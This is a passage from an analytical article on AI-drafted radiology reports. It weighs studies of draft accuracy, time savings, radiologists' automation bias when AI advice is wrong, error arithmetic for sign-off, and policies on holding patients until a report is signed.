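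At face value, the drafts were more accurate than the radiologists' reports. But 6.5% is a high rate of significant errors for ordinary reports. The rate could be high if the reviewers rated errors on the same subset of scans, because a radiologist has more chances to make a mistake on a scan with a finding than on a normal one. In that case, the comparison between drafts and reports could still be fair, but neither rate would apply to all the scans a radiologist reads. Mosaic also tested its own product, and its parent company, Radiology Partners, stands to gain if radiologists can read more scans.

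### What "enhanced detection" counts

Mosaic's main result is an average "enhanced detection rate" of about 40%. This is the number of extra findings in the drafts that the experts confirmed, apparently as a percentage of the findings that radiologists had already reported. It can't be a percentage of all findings, because it reached 109.6% for one CT condition. The rate for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays was 46.5%, so for every 100 that radiologists had reported, the drafts contained 46 or 47 more.

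The 40% figure appears to be an unweighted average across conditions. The 35 CT conditions averaged 40.9%, the ten chest X-ray conditions 43.4%, and the five bone and abdominal conditions 23.9%, for an overall average of 39.7%. Rare and common conditions count equally in this average, so it doesn't mean a radiologist would see 40% more findings on an ordinary day.

A bigger problem is that the enhanced detection rate doesn't count what the software missed. Suppose radiologists reported 100 collapsed lungs and the drafts contained 50 that they had missed. The rate is 50% regardless of how many of the radiologists' 100 the drafts missed. If the drafts missed 20, the software found 130 of the 150 and did much better than the radiologists. If they missed 70, it found only 80 and did worse. The rate also doesn't count false alarms, and the panels could not find abnormalities that neither the software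 nor the radiologist had mentioned.

Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a study that published the missing numbers. Northwell Health, an American hospital network, silently ran 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries through Aidoc's software, which detects aneurysms but doesn't draft reports. The software found 55 aneurysms that were absent from the radiologists' reports, enough to raise detection by 39%, almost exactly Mosaic's average. But it also raised 46 false alarms that weren't in the reports, so a radiologist who accepted all its extra findings would have been wrong nearly half the time. It also missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists had found, which would have been lost if they had deleted everything the software hadn't marked.

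Not every extra finding would have changed a patient's care. Mosaic's rate was 73.4% for fractures on head CT, and some of those may have been old fractures that the radiologist saw and left out. Radiologists are less likely to have knowingly left out pancreatic masses, where the rate was 50.4%, or free air in the abdomen, which often means a hole in the gut, where it was 40.6%. Even if only half of these findings would have mattered to the patient, radiologists are missing things that a draft could show them.

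### Other drafting models do less well

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 studies published up to May 2026. In one of them, a large chest X-ray study, radiologists accepted the AI's unedited reports in 70.5% of ratings and human reports in 73.3%. They noted missed findings in 18.5% of ratings for AI reports and 17.8% for human reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. Several readers rated the same reports, so the 8,580 ratings for each type of report represent far fewer X-rays. EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*, apparently an account of the same study, gives the model's sensitivity as 95.3% for collapsed lungs but 83.2% across 13 types of finding, meaning it missed about one finding in six.

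In a second study in the review, ratings of the AI reports varied with the set of X-rays used. At least half of the raters judged the AI report as good as or better than the clinician's for 77.7% of the X-rays in one dataset but only 56.1% in another. Both AI and human reports contained clinically significant errors.

General-purpose models can be much worse at finding lung nodules than models trained on chest X-rays. DQBM, a University of Zurich department, tested six models that handle both images and text, without training them for the task, on 247 chest X-rays. CT scans showed which patients had nodules. The most sensitive model found 27.3% of the nodules, according to *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (2026). SimonMed started with a model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays and their reports, then trained it further on over 150,000 scans from its own outpatients. Sensitivity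 for nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity, so the model still missed about one nodule in five. The two tests used different X-rays, so their results are only roughly comparable. A hospital that buys a drafting model without testing it on local patients could get sensitivity closer to 63% than 81%.

Huang, Zhu and Ni judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias, and put 86 at high or serious risk. They had high or serious concerns about how researchers dealt with failed drafts in all 68 technical validation studies. A study that leaves out drafts too garbled to score makes the software look better than it would to a radiologist, who has to deal with those drafts too.

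Small samples are another weakness, because a few hundred scans will include few cases of rare diseases. Cognita Imaging has a $1.29 million FDA contract, running until December 2027, to test a cheaper way of checking reports. A jury of several language models will assess reports from about a million scans, and radiologists will settle the clinically important disagreements. The team will also draw smaller samples from these scans to see what a smaller study would have missed, which should help regulators decide how much evidence to require. But Cognita develops drafting models itself, so it is designing a test for the kind of product it makes. And if the jury only compares texts, it can't find an abnormality that all of the texts omit.

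### Signed reports at Northwestern

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) examined the everyday use of AI drafts at Northwestern's 12-hospital system in Illinois between November 2023 and April 2024. Northwestern built the model, and its drafts appeared in the reporting software within seconds. Radiologists got access in phases and could choose a template that contained the draft. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft to the last 11,980 that the same radiologists reported before they started using drafts. The X-rays were not randomised, so radiologists may have chosen the template more often for simple ones.

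Other radiologists scored 800 signed reports, 400 of which had started as AI drafts, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with AI drafts and to 16 of the earlier reports written without them.

These results rule out a large drop in accuracy, but not a modest one. If 4% of reports written without drafts and 6% of those written with them contained a significant error, 400 reports of each kind would include about 16 and 24 with errors, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The later corrections are even weaker evidence. Radiologists corrected only about one report in 700, so if Northwestern's error rate was near the usual 3–5%, most errors were never corrected.

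The radiologists edited the drafts before signing them, making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft on a typical chest X-ray and about 63 on other X-rays. These counts don't distinguish adding a missed fracture from rewording a sentence to suit the radiologist's preference, so they can't show how many of the changes made the report more accurate.

Northwestern also tested whether unedited drafts could be used to find unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. For eleven weeks, a program searched the drafts for 97,651 X-rays without alerting anyone. It flagged 78 X-rays, and the final reports confirmed a collapsed lung on 56. It caught 24 of the 33 urgent cases that radiologists had called clinicians about, and most of the nine it missed were small or uncertain. The flags were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while the radiologists' calls came after 24.5 minutes.

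One of the cases it picked up was a patient with a large collapsed lung who had gone home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed the collapse. The hospital recalled the patient six hours later, when a senior radiologist read the X-ray. The radiologist caught the error at sign-off, but an unsigned AI draft could have alerted the department before the patient left.

### Signed reports with First Read

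Aidoc's results are more favourable than Northwestern's. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study that Aidoc released on 30 November, covering more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones radiologists had written with First Read. They used an adapted version of RADPEER, a standard scale for reviewing colleagues' work.

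| Scan | Discrepancies without First Read | Discrepancies with First Read | Fewer per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 20 |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 15 |

The reviewers thought these discrepancies were likely to be clinically important. The rates without First Read are close to the usual 3–5%, which makes the comparison more believable than if the radiologists had done unusually badly.

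Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and the published rates don't show why some scans were read with First Read and others without it. If radiologists used it mainly on simple scans, or if those who used it most were also the best readers, the rate would have been lower even if the drafts were useless. Random assignment would rule out both explanations. A real improvement is still plausible, because Northwestern's model dates from 2023 and was tiny by current standards. Aidoc itself lists errors and automation bias among the known risks of AI-written reports, so its case for First Read depends on radiologists continuing to check the drafts.

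### Junior radiologists with a senior behind them

In *From Bench to Bedside*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed Janus-Pro-CXR from an open model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested it in several hospitals in China. To avoid comparing different cases, they had two junior radiologists report each patient's chest X-ray separately, one editing an AI draft and the other working without one. A senior radiologist then reviewed, revised and finalised the reports before clinicians used them.

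Experts gave the juniors' reports an average quality score of 4.37 with AI drafts and 4.11 without them. Both groups reported on the same patients, so the drafts probably caused the difference, unless the juniors who received them were more skilled to begin with.

The rate of pneumonia diagnoses was 55.2% among juniors with drafts and 36.4% among those without, although both groups assessed the same patients. One group must have been wrong about many of them, but the percentages don't show which. Bai and colleagues think the drafts gave juniors the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. That helps the patient only if the diagnosis is right. If it is wrong, an emergency doctor no longer sees the "possible" that would have prompted a second look.

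The trial also comes closest to scoring drafts before and after someone edits them. When experts compared reports with those radiologists had written unaided, most of the experts preferred the unedited AI report in 30% of cases and the version a junior had written with the draft in 52.7%. Editing therefore seems to have improved the drafts, but these preferences don't show how many errors the reports contained, and the juniors didn't sign the reports. The 4.37 can't be usefully compared with the 3.22 that unedited drafts scored elsewhere in the paper, because those drafts described 300 older X-rays. The published scores are for the juniors' reports, so they don't show what the senior radiologists changed.

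### How much time drafts save

| Study | Result with drafts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern | 159.8 seconds per X-ray, down from 189.2 (15.5% less) | The same radiologists before they had drafts |
| Janus-Pro-CXR | 119.4 seconds per chest X-ray, against 146.6 (18.5% less) | Other juniors reporting the same X-rays |
| Mosaic | "Efficiency" up by more than 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays | The same radiologists before they had drafts |

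Northwestern's saving of 29 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. The AI drafts probably account for at least part of it, because radiologists who didn't use them got no faster over the same period.

Mosaic's percentages may look larger partly because of how they are calculated. If "efficiency" means reports per hour, a 31% gain is the same as spending 24% less time on each report. Mosaic also counted only radiologists who had read at least 50 scans with drafts, which may have excluded those who disliked the drafts and stopped using them. The company's earlier figures varied widely. In November 2025 Radiology Partners estimated savings in reading time of "up to" 76%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology Partners acquires healthcare AI company for $80M*. That is a maximum, which is much less useful than an average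 to a hospital planning its rota. By March 2026 the figure for chest X-rays was an average efficiency gain of 18% (AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*).

A draft can also slow the radiologist down. In one study in Huang, Zhu and Ni's review, editing an AI-written impression, the short conclusion of a report, took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline. The AI's version also needed about twice as many word changes. In another study, however, AI help cut the reading time for brain MRI scans from 61 to 53 seconds.

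Huang and colleagues at Northwestern estimate that their 11,980 X-rays took 67 radiologist shifts instead of 79. Emergency patients would notice the difference only if the hospital used some of the 12 saved shifts to read weekend X-rays. The same is true of the time that autonomous reporting saves.

### Why these studies can't isolate the effect of sign-off

The rate of errors in signed reports depends on how good the drafts are and on what the reader does to them:

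signed error rate = draft error rate × (1 − share of errors corrected) + rate of new errors the reader adds

A study that scores only signed reports, as Northwestern's and Aidoc's did, can't show how much radiologists' corrections reduce errors. For example, two hospitals could both have significant errors in 3% of signed reports, with radiologists adding none of their own. At one, 3.75% of drafts have such errors and radiologists correct a fifth of them. At the other, 10% of drafts do and radiologists correct 70%. Releasing drafts unsigned would make little difference at the first hospital but would more than triple the errors at the second.

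Mosaic measured the error rate of drafts on old scans, but no radiologist used those drafts to write reports. Comparing Mosaic's 3.7% for drafts with Aidoc's 3.3% for signed chest X-ray reports wouldn't show the effect of editing, because the products, body parts and reviewers all differ.

Northwestern, Aidoc and the Janus-Pro-CXR trial compared radiologists who had drafts with radiologists who didn't. Hospitals can use this comparison to decide whether to buy the software. If a hospital already has the software and is deciding whether emergency staff may see drafts before a radiologist signs off, it needs to know how often radiologists change a draft in a way that matters to the patient.

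To measure the accuracy of AI drafts before and after editing, researchers would take a random sample of unedited drafts and pair each with its signed version. Experts with access to the images, and ideally to later scans, would score both without knowing which was which. They would count the errors that the radiologist removed, left in and added. Deleting a true finding would count as an added error.

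The sample would have to be large. If 4% of drafts contain a significant error, 1,000 pairs would include only about 40 faulty drafts, and the estimated share that radiologists corrected would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

Hospitals and companies already have the drafts and final reports needed to measure accuracy before and after editing. Northwestern stored both, so its researchers could count changed words. Cognita's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million scans, for radiologists to edit and sign, by 22 October 2026, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*. Mosaic also tracks how often radiologists keep or change the drafted findings, but its announcements don't include those figures. Until somebody publishes expert scores for both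 the drafts and the final reports, the most direct evidence on the share of AI errors that radiologists correct comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately show them wrong AI output.

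## Whether radiologists catch the mistakes in an AI draft

Suppose a woman has her wrist X-rayed on Saturday, and the AI draft misses a crack and reads "no fracture". The radiologist who opens the draft on Tuesday has sixty more scans to report. The hospital will recall her only if the radiologist sees the crack despite the draft. Sceptics of sign-off think the draft makes the radiologist less likely to see it.

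Without a draft, a radiologist has to search the image for findings to report. With one, she can check each sentence against the image instead. This works well for catching false statements, because she knows from the sentence where to look, but badly for omissions, because no sentence directs her to the missing finding. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that to spot an omission a clinician has to recognise what is absent. A radiology draft can also hide an omission behind a reassuring sentence, such as "the bones are normal".

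Radiologists can also miss mistakes out of habit. After a hundred drafts that were right about the bones, they have good reason to trust the next one. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that readers can't feel their own automation bias the way they feel tiredness.

Reading times give some reason to doubt that radiologists catch the mistakes in AI drafts. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median reporting time for normal chest X-rays fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds when radiologists had AI drafts. Much of that saving must come from less typing, but 12 seconds leaves little time to search an image. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which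 AI help cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the software found nothing, but reading time stayed at about 18.5 seconds for X-rays with findings. Readers sped up on the X-rays where an AI omission would do the most harm. A quick look may be enough for an obviously normal X-ray, though, so these times don't prove that anyone missed more.

### Whole drafts with planted errors

The experiment closest to everyday drafting is a small pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). One qualified radiologist and two trainees read 20 chest CT scans. The language model GPT-4 wrote simulated AI drafts from the original reports and, for half the scans, added one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding. The readers edited these drafts for some scans and a standard all-normal template for the others. An experienced radiologist then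 counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

Reports that started as AI drafts had 0.27 significant errors on average (about 8 in 30 reports), compared with 0.38 (about 11 in 29) for those that started from the template. The median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with AI drafts. With so few reports, a rough calculation from the published spread suggests that AI drafts could lead to anywhere from 45 fewer errors per 100 reports to 23 more. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same three people wrote all the reports.

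The pilot gives even less evidence about how many planted errors the readers caught. Only about 15 of the 30 drafts would have contained any, and the paper doesn't give the number that survived editing. If readers had corrected half of 15 faulty drafts, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way. A study with twenty scans and three readers is therefore too small to distinguish a group that catches a quarter of the errors from one that catches three-quarters.

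The pilot's software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which drew attention to an invented effusion but not to a missing one. The comparison group could leave out a finding by failing to change the template, so the pilot compared two kinds of pre-written text. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which now sells drafting software in Europe.

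More recent studies have mostly measured things other than whether radiologists catch mistakes. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists using its CT model halved their average interpretation and reporting time and gave favourable confidence ratings. Neither measure shows whether they caught the model's mistakes, because a radiologist who had overlooked an omission might also be fast and confident.

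*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) tested software that suggests the next phrase as the radiologist types. Three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays with and without it. They accepted 59% of the suggestions, and automatic scores of report quality stayed about the same. The researchers did not plant any wrong suggestions. The radiologists said the software rarely made errors, so they probably rejected many suggestions because of the wording.

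*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of six trainee radiologists and two medical students as they reported 35 chest X-rays. The four least experienced readers looked at each X-ray for 28 seconds when they wrote the report themselves, 17 seconds when they filled in an empty template and 9 seconds when AI had already filled it in. The four more experienced readers looked for 6 to 8 seconds in every condition. Although the less experienced readers spent less time looking at the X-rays with the AI's entries, their reports became more accurate. All the readers worked through the three conditions in the same order, with AI last, so practice may explain part of the change.

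### Wrong advice on mammograms

Researchers have tested wrong AI advice more thoroughly in breast screening, although the advice there is a mark or a category instead of a paragraph. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes detection software from before modern AI whose wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites a population-scale study in which accuracy was 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

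In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Two experiments published in 2026 used real software. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten NHS screening readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly marked. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly shifted the AI's category by one step on 30% of them.

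| Experiment | Without AI | With wrong AI | With right AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Not tested | 20% to 46% of mammograms rated correctly | 80% to 82% rated correctly |
| Taib and colleagues | 71% of the 14 cancers found | 39% found | – |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 86.2% accuracy on unaltered cases | Wrong advice followed in 36.1% of readings | 90.1% accuracy on unaltered cases, with heat maps |

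The fall from 71% to 39% is the most worrying result for sign-off because the same people, with a median of 14 years' experience, looked at the same cancers both times. The software had not marked those cancers, which is like an AI draft leaving out a finding.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The eye-tracking data only partly support this explanation. Readers paused on about 6% fewer points per second with AI (0.44, compared with 0.47 without it), but their detection of cancers in those cases fell by nearly half. They may have looked at many of the missed cancers and decided they were harmless.

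False marks did much less harm. With AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software placed three false marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

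Both results could also arise if readers were less willing to call women back in the second round, because they would then find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Readers always used AI in the second round, so the experiment can't fully separate that shift from the effect of the software. That shift is unlikely to account for the whole loss in cancer detection, but it could make the loss look larger.

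The Milan study tested whether forming an opinion first protects radiologists from following a wrong category. When they saw the wrong category before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct opinion to match it in 61 of 180. The second result is more convincing evidence of harm, because radiologists who saw the wrong category first might have chosen it anyway if it was close to the correct one.

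The most experienced radiologists made fewer mistakes in both studies, but they still made many. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment rated 20% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 46%. In Milan, where each group had only two people, the least experienced followed wrong advice 42% of the time and the most experienced 30%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

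In the Milan experiment, participants followed wrong AI advice about half as often when heat maps showed which part of the image had influenced the AI. But the session with heat maps came last, so the order may have affected the result. Another experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, found no clear benefit from explanations. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with biased AI and 63.9% of the time when explanations were added.

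All these experiments had far higher error rates than a hospital would expect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the 2023 figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A high error rate could exaggerate the total harm. It could also make readers more suspicious than they would be of software that errs once a month, so readers in practice might catch a smaller share of the errors.

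Correct advice also helps, and a hospital has to count both effects. In an experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. Based on these overall averages, the software would have to be wrong on nearly three-quarters of the images before it did net harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found cancers more accurately with AI while spending less time on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right place, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

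People defer to other people as well as to machines. In an earlier experiment cited in *Source-Dependent Deference*, bad advice reduced accuracy whether it supposedly came from AI or from a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI instead of a colleague. A consultant who signs a trainee's report faces much the same problem as one who signs an AI draft.

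### Omissions and false statements

An AI draft for the wrist X-ray might invent a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone near the thumb. The radiologist looks at the scaphoid, finds it intact and deletes the sentence. If the draft instead misses the real crack in the radius and says "no fracture", the radiologist can agree after a quick glance and leave the mistake in the report.

The mammography results fit this example, since the software's missing marks misled readers more than its false marks did. There is less evidence for written reports. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes a test in which researchers inserted 150 errors, including omissions, false additions and confusion of left and right, into 100 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and attending physicians caught 80.0%. But these readers were looking for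 mistakes in text and had no scan to interpret. They may have noticed an omission because it made the report contradict itself, but they would have no such clue in a draft that consistently calls a broken wrist normal.

*For the record* cites another favourable figure, from a study of medical notes made with speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor checking her own dictated note can remember what she meant to say, while a radiologist checking an AI draft has no memory of a fracture she hasn't seen.

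False statements may also matter less on average. Four radiologists read reports with planted errors for *RadMatch* (2026), a method of scoring reports finding by finding. The researchers had meant every error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the false findings insignificant. An invented patch of old scarring is a nuisance, but a patient could go without stroke treatment because of an invented brain bleed.

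Experts often disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-written reports and made 369 corrections between them. More than one radiologist made the same correction in only 74 cases, or 20%. They agreed even less about human-written reports. A study that relies on one expert to decide which errors a reader missed will therefore partly measure that expert's preferences.

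### Rejecting the AI when it is right

A radiologist who distrusts a good draft can also make it worse. In the eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, Khoobi and colleagues measured agreement with a panel of six experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Readers scored 0.58 when they wrote freely and 0.71 when they edited the AI's entries. The AI's entries scored 0.81 before anyone edited them, so the readers would have scored higher by signing them all unchanged.

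The readers had reason to be wary of the software, because the researchers had introduced it as a work in progress that might make mistakes. Six of the eight said they had little trust in it. None of the readers was a fully qualified radiologist. The AI was trained on graded reports from the same hospital, so some of its advantage may come from matching how that hospital uses "mild" and "moderate".

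Two studies of qualified staff at work show how much a radiologist could lose by ignoring the software. Gurabi and colleagues examined trauma X-rays in Budapest in two periods. In November 2023, radiologists reported without AI, and the researchers ran BoneView on the images later. In February 2024, radiologists reporting on 959 patients could consult BoneView's results if they wished. The third column covers the Northwell study of brain aneurysms. Several counts are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

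| | Fractures, November: no AI | Fractures, February: AI optional | Aneurysms, Northwell: AI hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both found it | 482 | 473 | 110 |
| Only the AI found it | 63 | 57 | 55 |
| Only the radiologists found it | 71 | 37 | 30 |
| False alarms from the AI alone | 30 | 31 | 46 |

The February radiologists missed 57 fractures that the software had found. It is unclear how many of these misses were rejections of correct advice, because nobody recorded when radiologists opened the AI result, and some may never have looked at it. The study also counted the software's "doubtful" marks as positive, so a radiologist may have seen one and reasonably disagreed with it.

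Judging by the November figures, making the AI available changed very little. Of the fractures that the software found, radiologists missed 11.6% without the AI and 10.8% with it. If they had routinely opened the results and accepted even half of the additional fractures, the second figure should have been much lower.

The results for fractures that the software missed are better news for sign-off. The published totals imply that radiologists in February found all 37 of them, so there is no sign that the software's misses misled them. This may be because they seldom consulted it. A single specialist also decided which fractures were real, and could have overlooked some that both the software and the radiologists missed. In one case that the study did identify, both had missed a tiny fracture at the back of a 41-year-old woman's wrist.

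Radiologists at Northwell never saw the AI's findings, so they couldn't reject them, and the study measures the potential gain from using the software. The software found 84.6% of the known aneurysms, while the radiologists found 71.8%. According to Russo, many of the additional aneurysms were among the smallest. The extra AI marks were more reliable for inpatients, for whom 18 of 25 were real. For outpatients, the software added only four real aneurysms and more than four false alarms. Rejecting every extra mark would therefore have been fairly sensible for outpatients but would have missed many real aneurysms in inpatients.

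In other settings, radiologists can readily accept correct advice. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* tested a language model that suggested diagnoses from the written findings. Radiologists were right much more often with the model than without it. On average, they changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases, from wrong to right in 104 and from right to wrong in 24. Those 24 were about 6% of the diagnoses they had got right on their own. Juniors changed their diagnosis in 30% of cases and seniors in 21%.

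### How many errors remain after signing

A reader can spoil only a draft that was sound, so the formula for errors in signed reports becomes:

errors in signed reports = e(1 − k) + (1 − e)h

Here e is the share of drafts with a significant error, k is the share of those drafts that the radiologist corrects, and h is the share of the other drafts into which the radiologist introduces a significant error.

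The following values are illustrative, not measured. If 4% of drafts are faulty (e), radiologists correct 50% of the faulty drafts (k), and they introduce errors into 0.5% of the sound ones (h), then 400 of every 10,000 drafts are faulty. Radiologists correct 200 of those but introduce errors into 48 of the 9,600 sound drafts. That leaves 248 faulty signed reports, or about 2.5%, which is 152 fewer than the original 400.

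| Faulty drafts (e) | Share caught (k) | Sound drafts spoiled (h) | Faulty signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 4% | 20% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 4% | 20% | 2% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In the fourth row, sign-off makes the reports worse because a careless but opinionated reader adds more errors than she removes. Something like this happened when Khoobi and colleagues' readers edited the AI's entries. In the last row, the drafts are so good that the reader's corrections and new errors cancel out. Review reduces errors only if k is larger than h(1 − e)/e. With h at 0.5%, the reader must catch more than 12% of faulty drafts when e is 4%, but about half of them when e is 1%. So as drafting software improves, a hospital needs better reviewers for sign-off to improve accuracy at all.

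Better software might instead make radiologists worse at reviewing its work. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Vienna breast radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update. If an update made the system worse, e in the formula would rise suddenly while k stayed low.

The experiments only loosely constrain the inputs. Readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI missed in the NHS mammography experiment, and 80% to 89% of the errors planted in text. A k of 50% for full drafts is plausible, but so are much higher and lower values. The best clue to h comes from *RadMatch*, where radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, and rated none of them significant. That result is still compatible with a true rate of significant errors of up to about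 9%, and those radiologists were marking errors, not rewriting reports. Huang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in routine use at Northwestern, which is consistent with many combinations of e, k and h.

A single value of k also doesn't show whether readers catch omissions less often than false statements. Suppose 300 of the 400 faulty drafts omit a finding and 100 contain a false statement, and that readers catch 40% of the omissions and 80% of the false statements. The overall k is still 50%. But 180 of the 200 errors that survive review are omissions, which are the errors most likely to leave a fracture like the woman's untreated.

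## Whether waiting for a signed report reduces missed diagnoses at discharge

A woman with a cracked wrist went home on Saturday because a nurse practitioner saw no fracture. The hospital's rule about who could open the AI draft did not prevent her discharge, and a radiologist reviewing the draft on Tuesday could not undo it, even by catching every omission.

A hospital can withhold an AI draft until a credentialed reader signs the report without keeping the patient in the department until then, or do the reverse, though people often confuse the two policies. Withholding the draft protects patients from a clinician who acts on a false draft, but it can't prevent a missed diagnosis if the patient leaves before the report arrives. Keeping the patient until the report is signed can prevent one, as long as the reader sees what the clinician missed.

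### 10,000 X-rays under three rules

Suppose 10,000 patients have an X-ray for a suspected fracture, and 3,000 of them have one. A clinician working alone misses 10% of the fractures, and 80% of the patients with a missed fracture leave before anyone corrects the mistake. The number who go home undiagnosed is:

fractures × share missed × share who leave before correction = 3,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 240

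Now suppose that showing the clinician the AI output immediately cuts misses to 6%, and that a credentialed reader misses 3%. All these figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Fractures missed | Patients who go home undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the draft; the clinician decides alone | 300 | 240 |
| Show the AI output to the clinician at once | 180 | 144 |
| Hold the patient until a reader signs | 90 | 90 |

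The accuracy of the AI has no effect on the 240, because the clinician never sees the draft.

The figure of 90 includes every patient whose fracture the reader misses, on the assumption that they all go home because no later reading will correct the report. If a fifth of them stayed in hospital for another reason, the figure would be 72.

The mistakes also last for different lengths of time. When the report comes after discharge, a reader opens the X-ray a day or more later, and the hospital can recall most of the 240 or the 144 patients. When the reader has signed before discharge, nobody is due to look again, so some of the 90 patients may learn of the fracture only when the pain doesn't go away. The same reader would probably have missed most of those 90 fractures after discharge too. By holding patients until the report is signed, a hospital mainly gains several days of correct treatment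 and reaches patients it would never have managed to recall.

### When a reader signs before the patient leaves

The best evidence on making patients wait for a report predates fracture AI. In *The impact of immediate reporting on interpretive discrepancies and patient referral pathways*, Hardy, Snaith and Scally (2013) randomly assigned 1,502 patients with bone and joint injuries at five hospitals in northern England. Half waited in the radiology department while a reader, usually a reporting radiographer, wrote the report, then took it back to the emergency department. The other half got the usual service, in which the report took 1.09 days on average and sometimes more than nine.

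| | Immediate report | Delayed report |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray examinations | 839 | 849 |
| Injuries that emergency clinicians missed | 1 | 12 |
| False alarms by emergency clinicians | 14 | 35 |
| Patients recalled | 0 | 7 |
| Mean time in the emergency department | 137 minutes | 136 minutes |

About 30% of the examinations showed an injury, as in the worked example, so the 12 misses were roughly 5% of the injuries in that group. Waiting for the report added about five minutes in radiology but didn't lengthen the whole visit, perhaps because clinicians spent less time asking colleagues for a second opinion.

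The difference between 12 misses and one probably overstates the benefit. Hardy and colleagues counted a reading as correct whenever the clinician and the radiology reader agreed, and investigated only the disagreements. A clinician who has just read the report will usually agree with it. If the reader overlooked a fracture and the clinician accepted the report, the researchers recorded no error.

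The recall figures have a similar weakness. Patients in the immediate group had no later reading that could contradict the first, so that group was unlikely to have many recalls, however many fractures the staff had missed.

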